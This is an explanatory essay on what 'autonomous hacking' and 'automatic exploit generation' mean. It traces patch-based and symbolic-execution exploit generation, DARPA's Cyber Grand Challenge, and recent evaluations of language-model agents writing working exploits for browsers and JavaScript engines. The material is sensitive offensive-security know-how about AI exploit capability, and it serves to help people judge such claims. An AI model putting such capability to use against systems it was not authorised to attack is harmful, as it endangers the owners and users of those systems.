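# Autonomous hacking and automatic exploit generation: what the terms mean and how to judge claims about them

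## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the parts of a break-in

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a system built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known security flaws in test copies of real software. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) described the same system as an "intelligent scanner and crawler".

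A scanner is a tool that checks systems for signs of flaws already on its list, so the second description is much less alarming than the first. "Autonomous hacking" is a loose term for a computer system carrying out some or all of a break-in without a person directing each step. "Automatic exploit generation" is an older, narrower term for a machine producing a working exploit for a given program without a person writing or completing it. Rohlf, a security researcher, denied that the experiment showed either one, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still reports the result as autonomous exploitation. Readers need some vocabulary to follow the disagreement, and the example of a picture arriving on a phone can illustrate most of it.

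### A flaw in the software that opens pictures

On 20 August 2025 Apple released updates to fix a flaw in ImageIO, the part of its software that reads picture files. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.6.1* (2025) covers the Mac update, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw also affected iPhones and iPads. A picture file is a long string of numbers, and the software that opens it sets aside a stretch of memory to work in. A malicious file could make ImageIO write past the end of that stretch, into memory that held something else. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds write.

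A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what the system is meant to forbid. For example, a phone should display a photo without letting the file control what the phone does next. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a long-standing centre that coordinates the disclosure of such flaws, defines the term similarly and includes bad configuration and design decisions among the causes. A router shipped with a well-known password has a vulnerability even if all its code works as written. Official definitions vary widely. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen, including "The inability to withstand adversity".

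An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a forbidden result, such as running the attacker's code. In this example, it would be a picture file whose contents spill over and take control of the program reading them. A crashing input triggers the same vulnerability but only crashes the program, which shows that the flaw is real without giving anyone control. Security people often call such an input a proof of concept, or PoC.

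Not everyone distinguishes between the two. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if that effect is only to demonstrate that the vulnerability exists. By that definition, the crashing picture is already an exploit. So two people can agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it wrote an exploit.

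### Why a crash is not yet an attack

When stray data overwrites something a program needs, the program usually crashes. The phone's owner sees the photo app close and reopens it. To gain control, an attacker has to put particular values in particular places, such as where the program stores the address of its next instruction. That requires knowing where things are in memory, and modern operating systems deliberately randomize those locations.

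Crashes are also easy to cause. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University ran 1,168 programs from the Debian version of Linux on crude inputs and got 756 crashes in thirteen minutes. The crashes came from 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs, and the team still had to work out which of those bugs an attacker could use.

A 2025 flaw in how Windows handles pictures shows how wide the gap between a vulnerability and a working exploit can be. Microsoft had rated the vulnerability critical, and the security company ESET (2025) could crash a Windows component with an ordinary-looking JPG file. But the faulty code ran only when a program saved the picture again or made a thumbnail of it, not when the picture was opened. Even then, an attacker would already need considerable control over that program, including some way to learn its memory addresses. ESET judged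 large-scale exploitation "highly improbable".

More recently, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for Anthropic's AI models in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave the models 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser and asked them to work back to the flaws. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a crashing input for 14 of them and a working exploit for 8. A headline could truthfully report either number, but the 14 would mislead readers who took it for the number of ways to break in.

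Some of the difficulty comes from mitigations, which are defences built in to make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes one that comes with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The phone attaches a secret tag to each block of memory it allocates, gives neighbouring blocks different tags, and requires every read or write to carry the right one. If a write runs past the end of one block into the next, the tags don't match, so the hardware stops the write and the operating system can shut the program down. On a phone with this protection, an out-of-bounds write like the one in ImageIO should end in a crash, unless the stray data stays inside a single block. Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild several real exploits against the new defence and failed every time. Apple was testing its own product, but the mechanism makes the result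 easy to believe. An exploit written against software with its mitigations switched off may therefore not work on the version on people's phones.

### Patches, catalogue entries and the age of a flaw

Apple's update was a patch, a corrected version of the software. The flaw also received an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list that gives each known vulnerability an identification number, in this case CVE-2025-43300. Each number comes with a short text called the CVE description, which may contain little detail. The description for this flaw, republished on the site GCVE (2025), includes the type of error, the versions with the fix, and a warning that a malicious image may corrupt memory and that someone may already have used the flaw. It does not include the image format or any indication of what the malicious file looks like.

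The rest of the entry can provide more detail. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require at least one public reference with information about the specific vulnerability. That reference may be as brief as Apple's notice, but sometimes the links in a public database lead to working attack code, as Rohlf pointed out about the vulnerabilities used in the GPT-4 experiment. A system that can follow such links has a much easier task than one that has only the description.

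The patch also reveals information about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what changed, and work out what the mistake was. By 26 August, six days after Apple's release, the vulnerability-monitoring service Intruder (2025) noted that researchers studying the patch could trigger the crash. They had traced it to the code that unpacks one variety of JPEG, a detail missing from the CVE description.

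Before 20 August the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix available yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. After that date it was a one-day (or N-day), meaning that it had been disclosed and patched but was still present on every phone whose owner had not installed the update. One-days do a great deal of damage. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

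Organisations define "zero-day" differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat-intelligence group, counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. The group tracked 90 of those in 2025. Red Hat, the Linux company, uses the word for a vulnerability that becomes public while no patch exists. Apple announced the ImageIO flaw and its fix together, so by Red Hat's definition it was never a zero-day, although the press called it one. CERT/CC avoids the term in its guidance on disclosure. When a company says that its AI "found zero-days", it may mean only that nobody had reported those bugs before, not that an attacker could use them.

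### From choosing a target to taking the data

Using an exploit is one step in a break-in. Suppose an attacker wants to read a journalist's messages. The target is already chosen, so the attacker next looks for weaknesses by finding out which phone the journalist carries and whether it has the August update. If the update is missing, the attacker can send the picture and get in.

An attacker who gets into a phone may have little access at first, because the phone limits what each piece of software can reach. Code running inside the picture reader, for example, may be unable to read the messages. Reaching them usually takes a second vulnerability and perhaps a third. Security people call such a sequence an exploit chain, and Charrier and colleagues report several from 2025 that used three or more. If one flaw in a chain stops working, attackers can often swap in another, because memory flaws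 are "usually interchangeable", according to Apple. Apple's team tried such swaps on phones with the new memory tagging and could not repair the chains it tested. If the whole chain works, the attacker can copy the messages off the phone and would prefer to do so unnoticed.

Against a company, the same parts take longer and involve more machines. In 2025 an extortion group attacked organisations that ran Oracle E-Business Suite, a package for managing a firm's finances and operations. The exploit was essential to the operation, but most of the work was in other parts. According to Charrier and colleagues, the group was exploiting a zero-day in the software by 9 August, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and there was suspicious activity from 10 July. Executives began to receive e-mails alleging that the senders had stolen their data only in late September.

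Some break-ins need no exploit, because an attacker with a stolen password can simply log in. CERT/CC notes that a security incident may involve no vulnerability.

"Hacking" can refer to any one of these parts or to all of them together. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, an earlier post about a related GPT-4 paper, Rohlf (2024) complained that an instruction to "hack the website" could mean many different things, such as attacking the site's visitors or the database behind it. Similarly, a news report that "AI hacks bank" could describe a program that listed the bank's out-of-date servers, or one that chose the bank, broke in and stole its records.

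A result that covers only one part of a break-in can still matter. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also needs targets, a way to deliver the exploit and some means of avoiding detection. But they argue that writing the exploit has historically been the step most held back by a shortage of experts. If they are right, a machine that only writes exploits still removes the obstacle that kept many attackers out.

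### Agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it can describe an attack on the picture software, but it cannot open or send a file. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory and sets its limits.

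The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness sends the model a task and a list of the available tools, and the model writes a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. If a test picture fails to crash the program, the model can use the error message in its next attempt. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or uses up its allowance.

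In the Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues' harness gave the model a Linux machine with a command line and a text editor, but no internet access. It also supplied the text of each fix and ready-built copies of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after the change. Each attempt was limited to three million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. With internet access, the model might have found someone else's exploit, and without the two copies it could not have checked its guesses. Fang and colleagues included web search in their harness, and Rohlf's objection starts from that choice.

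A success rate measures a model and a harness together, so a report that names only the model leaves out part of the tested system. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, keeps the harness in its bug-hunting system and swaps in whichever model is currently best. It finds that different models turn up different shares of the bugs in the same code.

### Four questions

For the picture flaw, a system might produce a note that a phone lacks the August update, a file that crashes the picture reader, or a file that takes over the phone. People have used the word "hacking" for all of these.

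How much of an exploit a system worked out itself depends on what people gave it. A CVE description is a few sentences long, a patch shows where the mistake is, and a published exploit leaves little to do except run it. The tools in the harness also count, since a system with a browser can look up information that the prompt left out.

Xiao and colleagues counted a Firefox exploit as successful only if it read a random secret from a file protected by the browser's defences and failed on the patched version. Another test might accept a crash or an observer's report as proof of success.

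In the Firefox experiment, the researchers picked the 18 fixes, set up the machines and passed a crashing input from the first stage to the second. Nobody had to choose a victim or deliver an exploit. The researchers say the model wrote its eight exploits "autonomously", but the word applies only to the writing, which is one part of a break-in.

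## What automatic exploit generation meant before language models

Computers were producing exploits years before language models could program. This work came out of program analysis, a branch of computer science in which researchers examine a program's code to work out what it can do. They had to define automatic exploit generation precisely enough for a computer to attempt it, so their definitions are stricter than most later uses of the term.

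### Starting from a patch

In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, gave a machine a program P and its patched version P′, without telling it what the patch fixed. They also gave it a safety policy, a rule that sorts every run of a program into safe or unsafe. The rule might say, for instance, that a user's input must never overwrite the address of the program's next instruction. The machine had to find an input x such that

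policy(P(x)) = unsafe and policy(P′(x)) = safe

The input x must violate the rule on the old version but not on the new one. The second condition shows that x relies on the flaw that the patch fixed, because an input that violated the rule on both versions would rely on some other flaw.

Many flaws arise because a program accepts input that it should refuse, and programmers usually fix them by adding a check. The new check reveals where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it. The system therefore compares the old and fixed versions, lists the new checks and looks for an input that would fail one of them. It then runs the old program on that input while a monitor watches for a breach of the policy. Without this last step, the system would report many false positives, because the comparison also turns up changes unrelated to security.

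The team tried this on five Microsoft programs, using the executable files that Microsoft ships to customers, without source code. Comparing the two versions took up to about six minutes. After that, the quickest method for each program took between six seconds and two minutes. The team knew of no published exploit for three of the five flaws.

Brumley and colleagues counted any input that breaks the policy as an exploit, so their five exploits had different effects. One read files that a web server was supposed to keep hidden, and another froze the whole computer. The team confirmed these two by hand because its monitor could not detect either effect. The other three at first only crashed the program. To take control, the team had to launch them repeatedly until the program's memory happened to have the layout the exploit needed.

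The method works only if the patch adds a check. If a programmer fixes an overflow by enlarging the stretch of memory, there is no new check to fail. Even so, the team argued that defenders should treat anyone who has received a patch as already holding an exploit. It cited a study in which about 24 hours passed before 80% of the computers that used Windows Update had contacted it, so an attacker who could generate an exploit quickly would have most of a day to attack. In their Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave language models much the same problem, with a harder test of success.

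### Starting from the program alone

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, in *AEG*, took away the patch in 2011. Their system, also called AEG, receives one program that may or may not contain a flaw. It has to find a flaw, decide whether an attacker could use it, and write the exploit. They also narrowed the meaning of "exploit" to an input that takes control of the program and opens a shell, a command line from which an attacker can run further commands. Their condition for an exploit x is

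bug(x) AND exploit(x) = true

The first part is true if the input x makes the program break a safety rule, for example with an out-of-bounds write. The second part is true if x also achieves what the attacker wants. An input that crashes the program satisfies the first part but usually not the second.

Someone has to write the second formula before the search begins, which means deciding in advance what counts as success. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the same group's 2014 overview, notes that an intelligence agency might also count an input that leaks information, and a safety board might include one that stops a critical service.

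### A small program, solved by hand

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on an invented program that stores customers' lucky numbers. The program takes two whole numbers from 0 to 9, a position p and a value v. Its memory is a row of seven cells. Cells 1 to 5 are for lucky numbers, cell 6 holds the date, and cell 7 holds the number of the routine to run at the end. Normally that number is 5, and routine 5 prints "Saved". Routine 9 opens the administrator's page. There are no other routines. The program has three steps:

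1. If p is odd, stop.
2. Write v + 3 into cell p + 1.
3. Run the routine whose number is in cell 7.

The flaw is in step 2, which never checks that the cell is one of the customers' five.

An ordinary test would try particular numbers, such as p = 2 and v = 4, and see a 7 appear in cell 3. Symbolic execution runs the program with the letters p and v in place of numbers and records what must be true of them along each path. At step 1 the path splits. If p is odd, the program stops before writing anything, so that path is safe. If p is even, the program goes on to step 2, where the write is unsafe whenever the cell number is above 5. This gives the first formula:

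bug(p, v): p is even AND p + 1 > 5

The formula holds when p is 6 or 8, whatever v is, so 20 of the 100 possible inputs satisfy it. Eighteen of them only crash the program. With p = 8, the program tries to write to cell 9, which does not exist. With p = 6, it overwrites cell 7, but for eight of the ten values of v it then tries to run a routine that does not exist. When p is 6 and v is 2, it replaces the existing 5 with another 5, which changes nothing.

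An attacker who wants the administrator's page needs a 9 in cell 7:

exploit(p, v): p + 1 = 7 AND v + 3 = 9

The machine joins the two formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here only p = 6 and v = 6 satisfy the second formula, and they also satisfy the first, since 6 is even and 7 is greater than 5. The last step is to run the program on 6 and 6 and check whether the administrator's page opens.

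If step 1 rejected even numbers instead of odd ones, p = 6 would never reach step 2, and the solver would report that the formulas have no solution. The program would still have the flaw, because p = 9 would crash it, but an attacker could not use the flaw to reach the administrator's page.

The example also shows how much the two definitions differ. A patch could stop the program if p + 1 is greater than 5. A machine could find this new check by comparing the patched and unpatched versions. Any of the 20 inputs that fail the check is an exploit in the 2008 sense, but only one of them is an exploit in the 2011 sense.

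### From seven cells to real software

The invented program has only two paths, but in a real one each branch can double the number of paths, and loops can make the number infinite, so a tool that tried them all would never finish. Much of the work by Avgerinos and colleagues went into choosing which paths to try. Their system rules out unpromising inputs before the search starts. To find overflows, for example, it looks up the largest fixed stretch of memory in the source code and considers only inputs somewhat longer than that. It also gives priority to any path on which it has already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who has miscounted once may well do so again a few lines later. Without these methods, KLEE, the general-purpose tool on which the team built its system, found only one of the exploitable flaws.

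Source code does not show where things are in memory when a program runs. The invented program's cells have fixed numbers, but a real program's layout depends on the compiler, the operating system and even the length of the command that starts it. So when the system finds a flaw, it has the solver produce an input that triggers the flaw. It runs the compiled program on that input, reads the addresses it needs from memory, and puts them into the exploit formula. If the solver finds an answer, the system runs the program again and checks that a shell has opened. Otherwise it looks for another flaw.

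The team reported 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects. The exploits took just under two minutes on average, and the slowest took 21. Two were zero-days, meaning they used flaws that nobody had reported before. Both relied on settings that a user of the same computer controls, and the researchers granted that most such attacks are "not terribly exciting". They had also chosen the 14 projects from public lists of vulnerable software, so they knew in advance that each contained a flaw, although the system did not have this information.

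The paper describes the system as fully automatic, which is fair for ten of the 16 exploits. For five others, a person told the system something about the form of the input. For example, one mail program reached its faulty code only if the input looked like an e-mail address, so the researchers specified an @ sign. For the remaining exploit, they supplied a complete sample input. A person also had to compile each program in two forms before the system could start. None of this amounts to writing an exploit, but without those hints the system might have searched forever in six cases.

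### Easy targets

The 2011 system handled two kinds of flaw: overflows of a fixed stretch of memory, and mistakes in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. It needed the program's source code. The researchers said they were not trying to defeat common mitigations, such as randomized memory addresses. In the invented program, randomization would be like moving the routine number to a different cell each time the program starts, so the answer p = 6 would work only by luck.

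This was normal for the field. In the abstract of a 2014 Summercon talk, *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge*, the speaker complained that most research so far had assumed mitigations that were "disabled or very limited". Later tools made slow progress. In *SAEG*, Wu, Li and colleagues compared several of them and found that few could handle three standard mitigations at once. They built one that could, and tested it on 34 programs from hacking contests and ten from a government competition.

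The Carnegie Mellon group's next tool, Mayhem, works directly on executable files, so it doesn't need source code as the earlier tool did. The group ran Mayhem on the 52 bugs it had found by feeding crude inputs to Debian's programs, and examined each bug by hand. Five of the 52 would let an attacker take control. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of those five, each in 28 seconds or less. The solver failed on the fifth because of a single condition in the formula, which turned out to be unnecessary. After the researchers deleted it, the exploit took less than five seconds.

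As that failure shows, a flaw may be exploitable even when a tool produces no exploit, because the tool may have imposed one unnecessary condition. A working exploit, however, proves that the flaw is exploitable. A theorem in computer science rules out any tool that could always correctly determine whether a flaw is exploitable.

Program size was the most persistent limit. The group reported that, as of February 2013, such tools could typically find and exploit overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not in Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader, which attackers actually cared about. The group was optimistic about the future but wrote that automatic exploit generation was "far from being solved".

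### Why a faster solver would not have been enough

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, built one of the early systems for his master's thesis in 2009. It started from an input that crashed a program and, like the 2011 system, used a pair of formulas and a solver to look for an exploit. This worked on some software with few mitigations. Heelan explains why he gave up on the approach in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, a later account of the field and his doctoral research.

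Nobody knew how to apply the method to something as large as a web browser, but Heelan thinks the worse problem was conceptual. The method assumes that a machine can turn a crashing input into an exploit in one step, by changing parts of that input. People who write exploits rarely work that way. They still have much to do after they find a crash, and they often throw away most of the input that caused it. The finished exploit may be a small program that uses the flaw as one of several components.

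The heap is the part of memory that a program hands out in pieces as it runs. An overflow there is useful to an attacker only if something valuable lies next to the piece that overflows. To arrange that, the attacker makes the program request and release other pieces beforehand, in a suitable order. The formula contains no information about how to do this because the path to the original crash contains none. Similarly, if the lucky-number program placed its routine number within reach only after three earlier customers had used it, a formula covering one customer would have no solution. Heelan writes that "no amount of computational capacity or solver improvement" will help in such cases.

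This argument is persuasive and fits the results. Early systems did best on flaws that a single well-chosen input could exploit. Heelan saw the same weakness in every exploit generation system he knew of up to 2016.

Heelan was scathing about the 2011 paper, which claimed to disprove the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to create zero-day exploits. He replied that he had watched people who had never used a debugger learn to write exploits of that quality within days. He added that the upheaval predicted after the 2008 paper had not come, and that people were still studying patches with the tools they already had. The 2011 paper's stated scope supports his main point, since a system that ignores mitigations and large programs is little evidence of what attackers can do to a modern computer. The system does show that a machine can carry out the whole job on an easier target, which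 Heelan, whose own system had done something similar, never disputed.

For his doctorate, he divided exploit writing into stages and used a different search method for each. An exploit developer could also write a partial exploit, called a template, and have the system fill in the gaps, such as the sequence of requests that arranges the heap. He tested a complete system on ten flaws in the software that runs PHP and Python programs. In 2009 he had already suspected that helping exploit developers might be more useful than full automation, because each new kind of flaw required so much new code. He returned to the subject with language models in 2026.

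### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Meanwhile DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding full automation. On 4 August 2016 it held the final of a contest in Las Vegas where computers attacked one another's software and defended their own. DARPA's programme summary, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, describes the event as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final.

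Each team's machine received programs that nobody had analysed before, as executables without source code. It had to find their flaws, write exploits against its rivals' copies and patch its own. People built the machines but took no part once play began. Play lasted a little over nine hours, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the final.

The rules made success easy to verify. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), written by the team that came third, explains that the machines sent their exploits to the organisers, who ran them against the other teams' copies of the program. The machines could not attack each other directly. A machine's score for each program depended on how many rivals its exploit hit, whether anyone had broken into its own copy, and how well that copy still worked after patching. The last factor kept teams from protecting a program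 by disabling its normal functions.

Because of this scoring, the machine that landed the most exploits did not necessarily win. Mayhem, which shared its name with Carnegie Mellon's earlier tool, won the $2 million first prize (DARPA, 2016). Team Shellphish report that their machine, Mechanical Phish, landed more successful exploits than any other but lost points through its game strategy.

*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) reports that the machines together exploited 20 of the 82 programs, though elsewhere it puts the number of programs at 87. The programs included games and web servers, and some were quite complex. But they ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. Its designers deliberately made it less useful for general computing, according to LegitBS's guide for contestants, *What is DECREE?* (2016).

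A program asks its operating system for services, such as opening a file, through system calls. DECREE had seven, which let a program stop, send data, receive data, wait, obtain memory, release memory, and get random numbers. A program could not store files. According to the description of *cb-multios*, a later collection of the contest programs, the programs also could not run several threads or share memory with one another. DECREE kept unpredictable behaviour to a minimum, so a run was easy to repeat, according to *Pandora* (2020), a paper on a test range that reused DECREE.

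All of this reduced the work an exploit generator had to do. A tool that uses symbolic execution needs a model of every system call that might affect the program, and the 2011 system had needed about 70. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. The machines also received their targets from the organisers and sent their exploits back through the same channel. On a real network, a system would have had to find its own targets and a way to reach them.

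DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the final, invited Mayhem to play against human teams over the following days. Mike Walker, DARPA's programme manager, said in advance that any finish except last place would be shocking. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that playing against people exposed a weakness in the machines, which could not easily determine what some applications were for and so could not produce the inputs that would put those applications into an unsafe state. People could do this even without expertise. When the researchers let untrained helpers suggest inputs to a version of Mechanical Phish, the number of bugs it found in 85 programs rose from 36 to 56.

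### Who did what

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also describe how automatic a system is by dividing the work into three roles: deciding what to do next, doing it, and judging which results are good. In ordinary bug-hunting, a person sets up a tool, the tool generates thousands of inputs, and a person sorts through the crashes. The machine does most of the labour, but people fill two of the three roles. The Cyber Grand Challenge required machines to fill all three.

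Slides for a 2015 talk at the security conference hack.lu defined automated exploitation more loosely, as generating a successful attack "with reduced or entirely without human interaction". Almost any tool reduces human interaction, so that definition would cover Heelan's templates and arguably a debugger.

The stricter tradition set a standard that does not depend on how the machine works. Researchers state what the machine receives, whether two versions of a program, the source code or only an executable. They set a test for the output that someone else could run, such as whether a shell opens. Nobody helps the machine between input and output. The early systems did not always meet this standard, as the hand-checked results of 2008 and the hints of 2011 show, but the researchers reported those exceptions, so readers can account for them.

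A system can meet the standard and still achieve very little. A few lines of code that tried all 100 inputs to the lucky-number program would find p = 6 and v = 6 without help, and this would count as automatic exploit generation. How much such a result matters depends on the size of the program, the kind of flaw and the mitigations that were switched on.

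## Telling scanning, known-step search and new exploit code apart

A script that tries all 100 inputs to the lucky-number program ends with a working exploit, and so does a system that studies a browser for hours and writes hundreds of lines of new code. Rohlf describes the GPT-4 system as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", which would put it much closer to the script. One way to judge such a description is to ask how much of the exploit already existed when the system started. The table sorts the answers into six grades, from the least new work to the most.

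| What the system did | What goes in | What comes out | Older tools that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a signature | A target and a list of known flaws | A list of flaws the target may have | Vulnerability scanners |
| Sent stored test inputs | A target and a list of prepared inputs | The inputs that worked, and sometimes data | Web scanners, sqlmap |
| Searched over combinations of known steps | A library of attack steps | A sequence of old steps that works | Attack planners, drawing on collections such as Metasploit |
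| Adapted a published exploit | An exploit that does not yet fit the target | A changed exploit that does | Exploit-transfer tools such as ShellSwap |
| Wrote an exploit from a description or patch | A few sentences, or two versions of a program | A new exploit for a known flaw | Patch-based exploit generation, for some simple flaws |
| Found the flaw and wrote the exploit | A program | A newly found flaw and an exploit for it | AEG and the Cyber Grand Challenge machines, on easy targets |

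Most runs mix several of these activities. An agent may scan a target, try some stored inputs and then write code, so the grade should reflect the work that the result depended on. If an agent writes 200 lines of its own code but then gets in with a default password from a list, the break-in was a known-step search.

### What the older tools already did

A vulnerability scanner might read the version number of the server software behind a shop's website and look it up in a list of known flaws. A match doesn't prove that the site is vulnerable, because the shop may have switched off the faulty feature. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) gives this kind of lookup as an example of pattern-matching, which it considers a substantial part of penetration testing, the job of breaking into clients' systems with their permission. One of its authors did that job for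 13 years.

Other scanners submit prepared strings in each field and check how the site responds. The tool sqlmap looks for one kind of flaw, SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as if it were a command. It can also use the flaw to copy data out. *Agentic Security* (2026) rates sqlmap as one of the few tools whose output an agent can trust without interpreting it first. An agent that calls sqlmap could therefore steal a shop's whole customer database without writing any exploit code, so the harm an attack does is not good evidence of how much of it was new.

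Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits and other attack steps that a user selects and aims at a target. Software can also select the steps, and may combine known ones into a new route. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes older planners, such as Cauldron, that combined a scanner's results with a network map and an exploit database to work out likely routes through the network. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, CHECKMATE, which records what must be true before each Metasploit module can run and what will be true afterwards, so that a planner can link the modules together.

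Recognising a flaw is much easier than writing an exploit for it. Peng and colleagues ran 15 agent systems, all using the language model DeepSeek-v3.2, twice each against a practice server with a known 2021 flaw in the Apache web server. In 25 of the 30 runs, the system named the right CVE, usually as soon as it saw the version number. Only eight of those 25 runs succeeded. In the other 17, the system worked out how to read files on the server but never went on to try running code there.

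Two of the eight successes came from a system that had a ready-made exploit for this flaw in its library, and it stopped succeeding when the researchers removed the library. The other six came from six different systems that wrote an exploit on one run and failed on the other, so luck played some part. A table of results would not distinguish the stored exploit from the newly written ones.

Code that looks like an exploit may also do nothing. *PentestEval* (2025) gave language models explicit information about a weakness and asked for an exploit. The models scored 0.69 out of 1 for producing code that would run, but the exploits often did not have the intended effect. Some referred to files that did not exist.

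### What trying everything can and cannot do

If an attacker has 250 stored strings to try in each of the shop's forty fields, the whole job takes

40 × 250 = 10,000 requests.

At ten requests a second, a script finishes in under 17 minutes. It will find any flaw that one of those strings triggers in one of those fields, without creating any new code. Rerunning it will never find a flaw that needs a string not on the list.

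Combinations grow much faster. Suppose an attacker knows twenty possible steps, such as creating an account, uploading a file or changing a setting, and the break-in takes five of them in the right order. If steps can repeat, the number of sequences is

20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 3,200,000.

Trying every sequence at one second each would take 37 days, and the shop would probably notice the attempts. A sixth step would raise the total to 64 million sequences and the time to about two years.

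Guidance matters here, and it can come from knowledge or feedback. An attacker who knows enough to narrow the choice to three sensible steps at each of five points has only 3⁵ = 243 sequences to try, which takes about four minutes. Feedback can help even more. If the attacker can see whether each step worked before trying the next, each step takes at most twenty tries, and all five take at most 100. A combination lock that clicked at each correct digit would be easy to open for the same reason.

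A language model can supply both kinds of guidance, since it was trained on a great deal of text about attacks and can interpret error messages. But using a model does not guarantee that the search is well guided. Peng and colleagues found that as tasks got harder, most systems made more attempts with much the same mix of tools. One system's average rose from 155 tool calls on easy tasks to 506 on hard ones, while the mix barely changed. Another averaged 801 calls on hard tasks but scored 28 overall, compared with 88 for the top system, which made far fewer calls.

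The number of attempts in a report means little unless the report also gives the number of possibilities. Sending every request on a list of 10,000 takes no intelligence, but something must have guided a system that finds the one working sequence among 3.2 million in 200 tries.

### Exploit writing as search

In January 2026, Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that writing exploits is a search that language models can now guide well enough to succeed. An agent can read source code, watch a program in a debugger, and write and rewrite whole programs of its own, while the solver-based systems he had given up on could only vary parts of a single input.

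Heelan built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave them a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He set six scenarios with different mitigations, restrictions and goals, such as opening a shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run with Opus 4.5. Most of the challenges took less than an hour.

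In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a particular piece of text to a file, but Heelan had removed QuickJS's own file-handling functions and blocked the usual trick of opening a shell. Several other mitigations were also switched on. GPT-5.2 solved it in a run that took a little over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. Its solution chained seven function calls in a way Heelan had not seen before and could not find described online, though he suspected professionals might know it.

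The agent was searching, but the model must have ruled out nearly all the possible chains before trying them. If the agent had 1,000 functions to choose from, there would be 10²¹ possible chains of seven, and a computer testing a million chains a second would need more than 30 million years to try them all.

Heelan thinks a task can be "industrialised" in this way if an agent can explore possible solutions without a person's help and has a fast, accurate and automatic way of checking them. Exploits are easy to check because they make a program do something it otherwise cannot. QuickJS could not normally open a network connection, for example, so if a connection arrived after the exploit ran, the exploit had worked. Where both conditions hold, Heelan expects an attacker's output to depend on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. In his experiments, the models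 were still finding solutions when he ran out of money.

This makes it harder to draw a sharp line between search and skill. Heelan's agents may have just tried things until one worked, but many human exploit developers also work by testing guesses in a debugger. A better objection to a claim of skill would be that the system had only a short list of possibilities to try or that someone else had supplied the pieces.

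Heelan acknowledged two limits of his experiment. QuickJS has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the mitigations, as human developers usually do, rather than on a new and general way to defeat them. Only the way they combined those gaps was new.

Later tests have largely resolved the worry about size. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its mitigations switched on. Claude Mythos Preview used 18 of them to run code of its choosing. It had the patch for each flaw, so it did not have to find the flaws itself.

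The same test shows that giving a model more compute is not enough. The eight publicly available models mostly got stuck much earlier, often with plenty of their 300 permitted turns left. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *ExploitGym*, where they gave two Anthropic models six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour. Heelan had allowed for this, saying that a model needs some basic ability before extra tokens help.

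Heelan was also less confident about the rest of a break-in. An attacker can rehearse an exploit in private and use it only when it works, but one wrong step while moving through a company's network can alert the defenders and end the operation. He suggested watching for companies that successfully sell agents to run other firms' live computer systems. Those agents face a similar problem because they can't retry after a mistake like deleting the main database.

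### Is adapting found code "generation"?

The hardest grade to judge is an exploit adapted from someone else's. A published exploit already shows how to turn the flaw into control of a target, which is the difficult part. If a system only fills in a new target's address, it is hard to say that it generated anything.

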